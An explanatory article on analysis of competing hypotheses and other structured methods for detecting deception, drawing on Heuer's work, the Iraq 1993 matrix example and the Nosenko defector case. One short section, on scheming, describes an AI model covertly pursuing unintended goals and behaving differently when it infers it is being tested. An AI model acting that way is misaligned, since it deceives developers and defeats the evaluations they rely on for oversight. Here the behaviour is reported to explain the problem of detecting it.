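# Analysis of competing hypotheses and structured methods for detecting deception

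## What the methods are for and why deception is hard to detect

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that colleagues can check it. Intelligence services use them on many kinds of question, including whether an adversary is deceiving them. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an eight-step method built on a matrix that compares each item of evidence with every rival explanation. It was devised by Richards Heuer, who spent 24 years in the CIA's operations directorate before moving to its analytical side in 1975. Analysts also use four checklists, covering an adversary's motive, opportunity and means; its past practice; the sources; and the evidence itself.

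### The basic terms

Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, distinguish denial, which blocks information that could reveal the truth to an opponent, from deception, which leads an opponent to believe something false. The two usually go together. In the 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted its armed forces, Germany practised denial by hiding weapons from Allied inspectors. It also practised deception by setting up "Advertising Squadrons", which claimed to do skywriting but were in fact the first units of a new air force. This deception depended on denial, because the skywriting story could persuade only inspectors who had not seen what the squadrons really did.

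In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) uses "hypothesis" to mean any potential explanation or conclusion that an analyst tests against evidence. For example, "the squadrons sell advertising" and "the squadrons train military pilots" are rival hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness the patient has.

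The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, imagine that sensors detect krypton gas in a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. They treat the gas as a by-product of uranium enrichment, but engineers also use it to test pipelines for leaks. If sensors would detect the gas 90% of the time when the country was enriching uranium and 60% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the detection would be only weak evidence of enrichment. People tend to overlook the 60% because they ask only how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind.

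A base rate is how often something occurs in the relevant class of cases. If 85 of every 100 fighter aircraft in an area are Vietnamese, the base rate of Vietnamese fighters there is 85%. A false alarm is a finding of deception where there was none. For example, in November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came and no attack followed.

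### Heuer's argument about expectations

The case for written procedures rests largely on *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981), which drew on experimental psychology. In Heuer's account, analysts usually meet a problem early, when reports are few and unclear. The more ambiguous the information, the more their first impression depends on what they already expected. Later reports arrive one at a time, and each is small enough to fit that impression, so none forces them to reconsider the evidence as a whole. A review of American intelligence before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's instead of going back over the accumulated evidence. Once a judgment is in writing, the analyst and the office also have a stake in keeping it.

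A deceiver therefore does best by reinforcing what the target already believes, because the target will then explain away stray signs of the truth without help. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, hoping to make its other turned agents look more credible. The Germans went on trusting him no matter how blatantly he behaved.

Heuer also drew on Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The target received some warning in every case. The success rate probably overstates how often deception works, because a ruse that the target ignored leaves historians little to find. The finding about warnings is harder to dismiss, and it shows that leaks very often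 failed to expose the plan when they should have.

Heuer thought that making analysts more suspicious could make deception more likely to succeed. For example, an army might expect an attack in the north, and the enemy might feed it reports of preparations there while massing troops in the south. If the army's intelligence staff is then warned to beware of deception, it will look for reports that seem wrong, and those will be the few from the south. It will throw out the true evidence and keep the planted evidence. Even analysts who distrust every report equally must rely more on their preconceptions, which the deceiver is exploiting.

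Alertness to deception can also lead analysts to see it where there is none. Deception is an attractive explanation because it attributes puzzling events to an orderly plan, when the real cause may be a blunder or an order that someone failed to carry out. Past deceptions are also easier to remember than occasions without one, and it is satisfying to think an enemy devious. Once an analyst assumes deception, Heuer wrote, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation", since the analyst can read nearly any fact as part of the plot.

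Heuer was sceptical of two other remedies. Collecting more information tends to make analysts more confident but no more accurate, because they interpret it to fit what they already believe. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi had studied five surprise attacks and proposed giving more weight to concrete signs of preparation and less to long-held assumptions about the enemy's intentions. Heuer thought this might well be sound advice, but pointed out that Ben-Zvi had left out cases where analysts rightly discounted such signs as bluff or manoeuvres. Giving the signs more weight in every case would produce more false alarms.

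Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from laboratory experiments on ordinary judgment. Heuer repeated several of these experiments with intelligence analysts, but only as small classroom demonstrations, and he conceded that it is difficult to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. The mechanism is plausible and fits the cases, but the size of its effect in real intelligence work is unknown.

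Heuer proposed setting out several hypotheses, some that assume deception and some that do not, and asking what an observer should expect to see under each. The 1999 book adds a distinction between unproven and disproved hypotheses. A well-run deception leaves little evidence, so a lack of evidence is no reason to reject the deception hypothesis. This is in some tension with the earlier warning, because if almost nothing can disprove the hypothesis, analysts who must keep it until it is disproved will never drop it. Heuer allows analysts to reject it after a systematic search has found nothing, but the search only counts against deception if they have said beforehand what evidence they would expect to find if there were deception.

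### Why rarity matters

Suppose that 1 source in 100 is deceiving the service. A test catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 10% of honest sources. Applied to 10,000 sources, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest sources | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 flagged sources, 80 are deceivers, or about 7.5%. Most people guess far higher because they take the 80% as the answer. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so the odds after a flag are 8 to 99. The flag is quite informative, since it raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 7.5%, but the likelihood ratio would have to be 99 to make the odds even.

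The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for the screening of government employees. It imagined 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and a test more accurate than any polygraph is likely to be in the field. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20, it would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. The report found that the number of false alarms per deceiver caught depends much more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy. For a test of given accuracy, an agency can reduce false alarms only by requiring stronger signs of deception before it flags anyone, which lets more spies pass.

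Base rates are seldom known, and they depend on the class of cases one picks. Stech and Elsässer treat deception as a rare event, which is reasonable for everyday reporting but may be wrong for major military strategy. Heuer cites Whaley's rough estimate that deception and surprise were both absent from only a third to a half of the cases of "grand strategy" in the period. If deception were present half the time, 89% of the cases flagged by the test in the table would be real deceptions. So people who disagree about whether an adversary is lying can really be disagreeing about which past cases resemble the present one.

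### Judging a person and judging a body of evidence

Much research on lie detection concerns demeanour. The chapter on deception in the National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) covers only face-to-face conversation between two people and "leakage", the signs that give a liar away. Polygraph tests apply the same idea to breathing and blood flow. They do better than chance when examiners ask suspects about a specific known crime. But according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), nobody has verified the theories that connect lying to these bodily responses, anxiety about the test can affect the result, and people can learn to imitate some of a truthful person's responses.

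Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of what an organised adversary does. Godson and Wirtz write that a deception campaign benefits from an overall plan, an understanding of what the target will find plausible, channels to carry the false story, and feedback on whether the target believes it. The channels may include diplomats, academics and business travellers who come across information apparently by accident. These messengers can sincerely believe what they report, in which case questioning them, with or without a machine, would not reveal a lie.

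Stech and Elsässer make a related distinction between local and global deception. Deception is local when an agent invents a report to earn more money, and global when a double agent reports as part of an adversary's plan. A single report from either agent may look the same. Telling them apart takes many reports, because a coordinated deception should be consistent over time and across different collectors, while unrelated lies and faulty sensors are unlikely to follow a pattern.

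Deception weakens the reassurance that analysts usually take from agreement among sources. If three independent reports each favor an attack in the north with a likelihood ratio of 8, their combined ratio is 512. But if one adversary is feeding all three channels, the reports are not independent and the ratios cannot simply be multiplied. The reports may also be just as likely if the enemy is only feigning an attack there, in which case they do not help distinguish a real attack from a feint. An analyst who has never listed a feint as a hypothesis has nothing to prompt them to check for this. ACH and the checklists are for assessing a body of evidence that someone may have shaped, and they offer little help in judging from a person's demeanor whether that person is lying.

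### Scheming, and two ways to be wrong

Scheming is an AI model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend while it appears to comply. Developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests, but *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that a model may change its behaviour when it infers that it is being tested. A model could therefore produce a clean record by behaving differently during tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns of the opposite error, in which researchers have read hidden intent into behaviour with more ordinary explanations, such as a model simply following the instructions in its prompt.

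An observer can miss a deception or see one that is not there, and guarding against either mistake tends to make the other more likely. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The targets believed all five of the fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications. They judged only one of the ten plans correctly, where guessing would average five, though ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

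False alarms of this kind may be more common than the record suggests because, as Heuer observed, historians are less likely to study them than deceptions that worked. The Japanese navy missed an American deception before the Battle of Midway in 1942 and lost four aircraft carriers. The CIA had the opposite problem with Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence, because officers who suspected that he was a plant could make almost any fact about him fit their suspicion.

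## Heuer's matrix: predicting Iraq's response to the 1993 American strike

In June 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in Baghdad, after concluding that Iraq had plotted to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush. Heuer uses the question of whether Saddam Hussein would retaliate to teach ACH in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the eighth chapter of his 1999 book. He invented the evidence and the ratings, so the example illustrates the method but does not test its accuracy.

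According to Heuer, most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, but much of the same evidence would also support other answers, and analysts who stop there never find this out. Comparing several answers at once is harder because few people can keep even three to five hypotheses in mind while working out how every report bears on each of them, so Heuer has analysts make the comparison on paper.

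### The eight steps

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommends that a group of analysts with different backgrounds list every possibility before judging any. He says there is no correct number of hypotheses, but advises including more when the uncertainty or the stakes are greater, and thinks that more than seven may be unmanageable. The Iraq example has three: Iraq will not retaliate (H1), it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions (H2), or it is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps on a CIA installation (H3).

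In step 2, analysts list the evidence, which for Heuer includes their own assumptions and things that have not happened. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should expect to see if it were true. If they do not see it, they ask whether it has not happened, someone is hiding it, or nobody has looked.

In step 3, analysts fill in the matrix one row at a time. Each row holds one item of evidence, which they mark as consistent (+) or inconsistent (−) with each hypothesis. A double minus means the item is a very strong argument against that hypothesis.

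| Evidence | H1: no retaliation | H2: minor terrorism | H3: major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. Saddam says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| E2. Iraq mounted no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| E3. Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke another war with the United States | + | + | − |
| E4. Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
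| E5. Iraq tells its embassies to tighten their security | − | + | + |
| E6. Assumption: doing nothing would cost Saddam an unacceptable loss of face | −− | + | + |

Saddam's statement has a plus in every column. He would probably make it if he meant to do nothing, but he would also have good reason to make it if he were planning an attack, to put the Americans off their guard. Suppose he would make the statement 90% of the time when he planned nothing and 80% of the time when he planned to strike. The likelihood ratio would be 1.125, which would move an analyst from 50% to about 53% confidence that he would hold back. Heuer gives the statement no credence, and adds that a public threat would be no more useful, since Saddam might not carry it out. The radio broadcasts are diagnostic because Iraq is more likely to send extra messages to its agents if it is planning something. They help to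 separate H1 from H2 and H3, but not H2 from H3.

In step 4, analysts revise the matrix. They may reword a hypothesis, add one, or merge two that the evidence cannot separate. They also move items with no diagnostic value, such as E1, to a separate list as a record of what they considered.

Step 5 is to work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. If the double minus counts as two, H1 has four minuses, H3 has two and H2 has none, so H2, minor terrorism, is the leading hypothesis.

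In step 6, analysts test how far that conclusion depends on a few items. Without E6, H1 has two minuses instead of four, level with H3. The remaining two, E4 and E5, would also fit a government that fears a second American strike and is warning its agents and embassies. If analysts accept that reading, H1 has no minuses left and ties with H2. The judgment that Iraq will retaliate depends on an assumption about Saddam's pride and on one interpretation of two ambiguous signs. Heuer would have analysts recheck these items, going back to the original sources if necessary.

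In step 7, analysts report how likely all the hypotheses are and why they rejected the weaker ones. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves a 15% to 45% chance that a decision based on the judgment will go wrong. In step 8, they name future events that would change the assessment. In the Iraqi case, one might be discovering Iraqi agents watching an American embassy. Analysts who have named such an event in advance will find it harder to explain away when it happens.

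### The rule of least evidence against

In step 5, Heuer favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, although Heuer credits only the scientific method in the chapter. Popper argued that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Heuer likewise argues that analysts can easily list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, but one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it.

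Intelligence evidence seldom refutes a hypothesis outright, however, as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Longer radio broadcasts make it less likely that Iraq will do nothing, but how much less depends on how often Iraq sends long broadcasts for other reasons. Once inconsistency is a matter of degree, most of the difference between evidence for and evidence against disappears, because if one of three hypotheses must be true, anything that makes one less likely makes the other two, taken together, more likely. Heuer also goes further than Popper when he treats the hypothesis with the fewest minuses as probably the most likely, since Popper denied that a theory becomes probable by surviving tests.

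The rule also favours vague hypotheses. "Some minor terrorist actions" covers so many possibilities that none of the six items counts against it, which is partly why it wins.

Heuer did not want analysts to follow the count mechanically. He calls it a rough ranking and writes that "you, not the matrix, must make the decision." He reasons that an analyst who disagrees with the result must have left something out and should add it. This is sensible if the matrix is only a record of the analyst's thinking, but it also lets an analyst with a favourite hypothesis keep adding rows until the matrix supports it. Intel Today's *Remembering CIA Psychologist Richards "Dick" J. Heuer Jr* (2025) reproduces a later version of the eight steps, in which analysts compare their personal conclusions with the matrix's "inconsistency scores". This at least shows any disagreement before analysts change the matrix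 to remove it.

### What the count leaves out

An invented example shows how counting can go wrong. An army has gathered near a border, and analysts want to know whether it is preparing to attack or holding an exercise. Nearby field hospitals have received fresh blood, which would happen before 60% of attacks but only 2% of exercises. A newspaper reports that the army has called up no reservists. Analysts would expect such a report before 30% of attacks and 60% of exercises. A radio station then repeats the newspaper's story, and a diplomat who heard the broadcast passes it on.

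| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Likelihood ratio for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals receive fresh blood | + | − | 30 |
| Newspaper: no reservists called up | − | + | 1/2 |
| Radio station repeats the newspaper | − | + | 1 |
| Diplomat repeats the radio station | − | + | 1 |

The attack hypothesis has three minuses and the exercise hypothesis has one, so the count favours an exercise. But the product of the likelihood ratios is 15, which turns even odds into a 94% probability of attack. If the analysts wrongly treated the three reports about reservists as independent, the product would be 30 × 1/8, or 3.75, and the probability would be 79%. Counting the same report three times therefore understates the probability of attack, but the count favours the wrong hypothesis mainly because the blood gets no more weight than a newspaper story.

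A double minus for the blood would not be enough, because the exercise hypothesis would then have two minuses against three. Adding weights gives the same answer as multiplying likelihood ratios only if the weights are logarithms of the ratios. On that scale, the blood should count nearly five times as much as the newspaper report.

Later software partly does this. *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"* (Heuer, 2007) describes a program, available from the Palo Alto Research Center, in which analysts enter the type of source and rate each item's credibility and relevance as well as its consistency with each hypothesis. The program can then give more weight to inconsistencies that come from credible and relevant items. But a credible item may have little diagnostic value. Everyone may believe that Saddam made his statement, yet the statement is little help in predicting what he will do. Giving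 credible items more weight also does not solve the problem of repetition, since the newspaper, the radio station and the diplomat may all be credible.

Plus and minus signs are also easy to misuse, as *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) unintentionally shows. Its imaginary analyst must judge whether terrorists will attack oil facilities around Abadan in Iran. One row gives the output of Abadan's refinery and has a minus for the hypothesis that there will be no attack. Yet the refinery would produce the same amount of oil whether or not anyone meant to bomb it. The paper seems to use a minus for any evidence that doesn't support a hypothesis. As a result, "no attack" has a minus in all seven rows, and under Heuer's rule it would be the first hypothesis rejected.

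Valtorta and colleagues mainly propose turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which probabilities link hypotheses, evidence and the factors that connect them. There, the three reports about reservists could all be linked to a single node for the newspaper. A plain matrix cannot show that connection, which they consider a particularly serious problem when analysts deal with rumours and deception. They had not yet tried the network in an operational setting. Heuer mentions a simpler refinement that replaces the signs with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true. Stech and Elsässer later built their version of ACH for the Midway case on such likelihoods.

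### Deception as a hypothesis

Heuer's advice to keep a deception hypothesis until analysts have disproved it, or have searched systematically and found nothing, fits badly with the rule of choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Suppose we add a fourth hypothesis to the Iraqi matrix, that Iraq is planning a major attack and hiding it behind signs of restraint. Saddam's promise not to retaliate is what a deceiver would say. The absence of terrorism in 1991 no longer counts against a major attack, since Iraq may have been saving its agents. Iraq's fear of another war doesn't count against it either, because Iraq may expect to conceal its part in the attack. The last three items of evidence already fit a major attack. The new hypothesis therefore has no minuses, which ties it with minor terrorism and puts it ahead of H3, although it differs from H3 only by explaining away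 the evidence against a major attack.

This would happen in almost any matrix. A deceiver tries to make the evidence fit a false hypothesis, so evidence that fits the false hypothesis also fits the deception hypothesis. Step 4 does not help, because analysts delete only the items that fit every hypothesis, so evidence against an honest explanation stays in the matrix.

Heuer's favourite example of the opposite mistake is India's nuclear test of May 1998. American intelligence had reported that there was no indication India would test soon. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of the failure, quoted that judgment at a news conference. Heuer objected that the judgment confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. India had done little to hide its test preparations in 1995 and 1996, and the United States had discovered them and pressed India into cancelling, so India had a motive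 to hide them the next time. Heuer advises analysts to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence of something before writing that there is none.

That is good advice, but Heuer claims too much for it. In 2007 he said that the failure would not have happened if analysts had used ACH, because they would certainly have included a concealed test among their hypotheses. Step 1 cannot guarantee this, and Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all possibilities. He also concedes that the hypothesis would have been very difficult to refute. If so, it would have been just as difficult to refute in 1997, when India did not test. Keeping it in the matrix might have led the agencies to watch the test site more closely, which would have been valuable, but they still would not have known when to warn of a test.

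Two of Heuer's suggestions can help analysts rule out a deception hypothesis. In step 3, they can note how easily an adversary could hide or fake each item of evidence, and whether it would have a reason to. In step 6, they can put themselves in the position of the enemy's deception planner, weigh the motive, opportunity, means, drawbacks and benefits, and ask whether the foreign government knows about their sources. If Iraq did not know that the Americans were monitoring its broadcasts, for instance, it had no reason to stage them. An act that would wreck the supposed plan, such as recalling the agents who were meant to carry it out, is also hard to dismiss as a trick.

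The hypothesis must also be specific, because a claim like "Iraq is deceiving us" rules out nothing. "Iraq will attack an American embassy within six months, and is using its public statements and a double agent to hide this" gives analysts channels to examine and a date by which the hypothesis has failed if no attack has occurred. Someone can still move the date, but colleagues can see the change and ask for a reason.

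Probabilities would also help, since a hypothesis that could explain anything should not get full credit for explaining what happened. Suppose that if Saddam were hiding an attack, he would be equally likely to promise restraint or keep silent. His promise would then be 50% likely if he were deceiving and perhaps 90% likely if he were sincere, so it would count modestly in favour of sincerity. Marking the promise with a plus under both hypotheses hides this difference. The evidence can make deception unlikely enough to set aside but cannot disprove it in Popper's sense, and Heuer does not say how unlikely is enough.

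### Where ACH came from and how it spread

According to Intel Today, Heuer first developed ACH in 1984 as the core of an interagency course on deception. Heuer said in 2007 that he had developed it more than 20 years earlier to analyse deception, but he did not mention the course. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, describes the course's origins in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020). About 75 officials and experts met in 1984 to debate whether the Soviet Union practised strategic deception against the United States, and they recommended a course. Robert Gates, then head of CIA analysis, had the training office set one up, and it began in 1985 with students from across the intelligence agencies. Heuer, Bruce and Tom Murray of the training office taught the first class. Intel Today is therefore right about the method's purpose, but the decision to hold the course came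 in 1984 and the first class in 1985.

In a tribute in CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, Bruce traces the idea behind the matrix to the earlier dispute over Nosenko. Heuer at first found the case against the defector persuasive, but later found the case for him more so. He concluded that both sides had argued like lawyers, choosing the evidence that suited them.

The advocates' best-known success against deception concerns Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. In March 1990 Libya staged a fire there, which American analysts believed had put the plant out of action. Bruce writes that a recent graduate of the course used ACH to show that the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties, while the plant went on working. The agencies corrected their earlier reports. But Bruce helped to found the course and gives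 no matrix, so readers cannot tell how much rating the evidence contributed, and simply asking whether the fire was real may have been enough.

The CIA's training office dropped the course after about six years, citing a lack of interest. ACH became widely known only later, through Heuer's book and the search for remedies after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Dhami et al. (2019) describe confirmation bias as a popular explanation for failures such as the Iraq judgment, and structured techniques as the intelligence community's attempt to help analysts avoid it. A 2004 American law calls for "alternative analysis" where appropriate. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* overstates this requirement when it says the law made structured techniques mandatory. By 2007 the CIA was using the software and several other American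 agencies were teaching it. ACH also entered the training of British defence intelligence analysts.

### The advocates' case

Heuer admits that going with the first answer that fits saves time and usually works. He objects that it gives no protection against surprise, which intelligence services exist largely to prevent. ACH makes analysts spend time on explanations they would otherwise neglect, and in his experience they often come away less sure of what they thought they knew. He regards this as a gain when the evidence is thin. They also tend to find that their judgment depends on a handful of items of evidence, so they know what to recheck and what further information to collect.

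The matrix also leaves an audit trail, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the row they dispute, which may be harder to do with an essay. If one analyst thinks Saddam could not bear the loss of face and another thinks he could easily claim victory and do nothing, their matrices will differ at E6, and they can argue about that instead of about Iraq in general. According to Heuer, many CIA users valued ACH most for understanding such differences between analysts or offices, and found that pointing to the matrix made arguments less personal.

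He hoped to build on this with a shared online version, in which any analyst could add an item of evidence and all the others would have to rate it. Agencies usually compared views only when a report was nearly finished and each had settled on a position. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA manager, told him that the last thing an author wants to hear at that stage is a new idea. A shared matrix would let analysts find their disagreements early enough to resolve them.

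Another advantage is simplicity. Heuer was writing for average analysts, who in his experience had no training in statistics and often no interest in it. A Bayesian network may handle the evidence better, but an office can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, and people can dispute the matrix without having studied probability.

Most of the support for these claims comes from users' impressions, reported by Heuer, and from people who taught the method. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques, and experiments such as *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* have cast doubt on whether ACH improves judgment. These doubts weaken the argument for the elimination rule more than the argument for an audit trail, because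 colleagues can inspect and dispute a matrix without counting the minuses.

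## Heuer's five tests for a suspected false defector: the Nosenko case

Heuer (1987), in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, asked how to decide whether one man who offers secrets is still working for the other side, a narrower problem than the ones ACH was built for. He had followed the Nosenko case inside the CIA from 1965 to 1969 and later read the agency's files, including six major studies that reached conflicting verdicts. He sorted their arguments into five approaches by what the analyst treats as the test of truth. Heuer was not neutral, and according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared by 1975 that his position in the affair would block his career in operations.

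Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer guarding a Soviet disarmament delegation, contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and agreed to spy for it. In January 1964 he returned and surprised the CIA by asking to defect at once and by saying he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. He insisted that the KGB had had nothing to do with Oswald. CIA officers already suspected that the KGB had sent him. They brought him to the United States, confined him from April 1964 and interrogated him, but he never confessed to being a plant. Bruce Solie, a CIA security officer, then began again with friendly questioning and concluded in October 1968 that Nosenko was genuine. The agency released him and hired him as a consultant in March 1969.

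### Motive

An analyst who uses the motive approach works like a prosecutor, first establishing that the adversary had a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive, then trying to reconstruct the plan from fragments of evidence. The first of the deception checklists covers the same three points.

By early 1963 the KGB seemed to have an obvious motive for sending a false defector. Western services had found its agents in senior posts, among them Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe, who ran West German counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. Two defectors, Anatoliy Golitsyn of the KGB and Michal Goleniewski of Polish intelligence, reported a Soviet agent, or mole, inside American intelligence. The Soviets had also arrested two important CIA sources in their military intelligence service, Pyotr Popov in 1959 and Oleg Penkovsky in 1962. If a mole had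 betrayed these two men, the KGB needed the CIA to believe they had been caught some other way.

Nosenko's explanation of how Popov was caught did not involve a mole. He said that a maid had put a special powder on the clothes of an American embassy officer, and that a sensor in the Soviet post had then picked out letters the officer mailed for the CIA. Nosenko also reported on about ten of the KGB operations that Golitsyn had described six months earlier, although the two had worked in different parts of the KGB. Golitsyn had predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him, and officers in the CIA's Soviet division decided that Nosenko was that person. Their suspicion grew into the "master plot" theory, in which about a dozen false sources were protecting a mole high in the CIA.

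All of this assumes there was a mole to protect. A false defector would offer an innocent explanation of Popov's arrest, but so would a genuine one if the mail really had exposed Popov. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for anyone who does not know how the KGB caught him. Nosenko's accusers took his explanation as a sign of deception because they believed in the mole, and then took the deception as further evidence of the mole.

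Heuer's general objection is that motive, opportunity and means show only what could have happened. Most people could cheat on their taxes and would gain by it, yet they don't. The overlap with Golitsyn's information also counted against the theory that Nosenko was sent to divert Western services. In three of the most important cases that both men reported, Nosenko's information was more detailed, and Western services used it to shut down the KGB's operations.

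### Anomalies

The most common approach in counterintelligence is to look for anything that seems wrong in a source's story. The Soviet division's written standard required a genuine defector's account to be coherent, consistent and, within reasonable limits, compatible with what the United States knew from other sources.

Nosenko did poorly. He gave three different dates for joining the KGB and lied about his rank. He said that in 1960 and 1961 he had been deputy chief of the section working against the American embassy, but he did not know about some of the section's operations. He also said the KGB had let Oswald, a former Marine radar operator, settle in the Soviet Union without asking him about his military service. In February 1967 Tennent Bagley, the division's deputy chief and the first CIA officer to meet Nosenko, submitted an 835-page report describing hundreds of gaps and discrepancies.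 It concluded that Nosenko was under KGB control and had probably never been a KGB officer, although Golitsyn had confirmed that he was one.

This approach works only if analysts know what is normal in the adversary's organisation and if honest people give orderly accounts of themselves. Nosenko was an unusual KGB officer and not especially honest. His father had been the Soviet minister of shipbuilding. In Heuer's account, Nosenko got into the KGB through a family friend and performed badly, but kept his job because his parents intervened. He gave a false date for joining the KGB to hide that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism.

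The CIA created some of the anomalies itself. Nosenko had said that an American sergeant recruited by the KGB was a repairman of code machines. His handlers translated "repairman" as "mechanic" and generally took it to mean a garage mechanic. When he corrected them in 1964, they accused him of changing his story.

The length of Bagley's list made it persuasive, but many of the items shared a cause, such as a faulty transcript or a boast about Nosenko's career, and so were not independent. No one knew, either, how many contradictions the same interrogation would have drawn from a defector known to be genuine. Three officers from the division reviewed the list in 1969 and readily agreed that most items were insignificant. They narrowed it to 14 and voted two to one that Nosenko was genuine.

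Heuer argues that some anomalies count in Nosenko's favour, since the KGB would surely have made a false defector memorise the date he joined. The point is fair, but it implies that getting dates right makes a defector less credible, so an analyst cannot count both confusion and accuracy in his favour. Heuer's picture of Nosenko as a privileged, erratic liar could also explain almost any further contradiction, which is much the same fault he found in the deception hypothesis.

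### Comparison with a trusted source

In the litmus test approach, analysts compare the suspect with a source they already trust. Nosenko's accusers compared him with Golitsyn. Nosenko failed the comparison because his reports pointed away from the mole that Golitsyn had described. Believers in the master plot then used Nosenko to test others. They suspected sources who supported his story, and they considered any source on Soviet intelligence who could not tell them about the plot to be part of it.

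A litmus test depends on the trusted source being right, and a loyal source can still be wrong. Golitsyn gave accurate reports about things he had learned in the KGB, but his prediction about false defectors was speculation. Heuer suggests that it may have grown from ideas that James Angleton, the head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, put to Golitsyn. Bagley (2007), in *Spy Wars*, says that Golitsyn took no part in the investigation and did not review transcripts of Nosenko's meetings until 1968. If so, Golitsyn did not direct the questioning, but his earlier warnings could still have shaped what the questioners expected to find.

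The CIA later applied the same test using other sources and got the opposite answer. Its officers said more than fifteen KGB defectors since 1964 had supported Nosenko. Bagley replies that five of the fifteen had never mentioned him, that others were not in the KGB when he defected, and that none had first-hand knowledge. If Bagley is right, several of these witnesses may only have been repeating the same rumour.

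### What the information cost the KGB

Solie relied mainly on the value of what Nosenko had told the CIA. Heuer calls this the cost accounting approach, which assumes that a deceiver will not give away more than it hopes to gain. Nosenko's supporters pointed to the espionage cases the FBI had developed from his information and to his leads to KGB agents in other countries. They thought the KGB would never have sacrificed so much, and concluded that the contradictions in his story must have an explanation other than deception.

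It is hard to estimate what the information was worth to the KGB. Bagley thinks it was worth very little. By his account, Nosenko exposed no agent who was still active, had current access to NATO governments' secrets and had escaped suspicion. The KGB had already dropped the sergeant who repaired code machines, and Golitsyn had already exposed John Vassall, a spy in the British Admiralty. These are good reasons to lower the estimate, though not to zero, because details that help a service stop a partly identified spy still harm the other side.

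People who are sure of a deception can also explain away any sacrifice the deceiver makes. Believers in the master plot thought that more valuable information only meant that a bigger deception was coming. Nosenko urged the CIA to recruit two Soviet officials connected with the United Nations. A memorandum in a study released by the CIA suggested that the KGB might be offering them as bait, so that it could later "discover" them and cause a political scandal. Heuer replies that nobody ever suggested a Soviet objective that the KGB could not have achieved with less sacrifice or risk.

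### Predictions

The predictive test resembles the last step of ACH. Analysts work out what should happen if the defector is genuine and what should happen if he is false, then wait to see which happens.

Golitsyn had predicted that another defector would appear and discredit him. Nosenko's arrival seemed to confirm the first part, but this was weak evidence because defectors appear from time to time anyway. The second part was a better test, and Nosenko did not fit it. He never criticised Golitsyn, and his information confirmed and added to Golitsyn's.

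If the master plot theory were true, the secret should also have leaked as more KGB officers defected. By 1987 none had reported the sort of high-level mole the theory required. The KGB might have told very few people, but Heuer notes that knowledge of Philby, Blake and Felfe had spread more widely inside the KGB than one might expect. Both results favour Nosenko, though they count more strongly against the master plot than against the simpler possibility that a few KGB officers sent one man on one mission.

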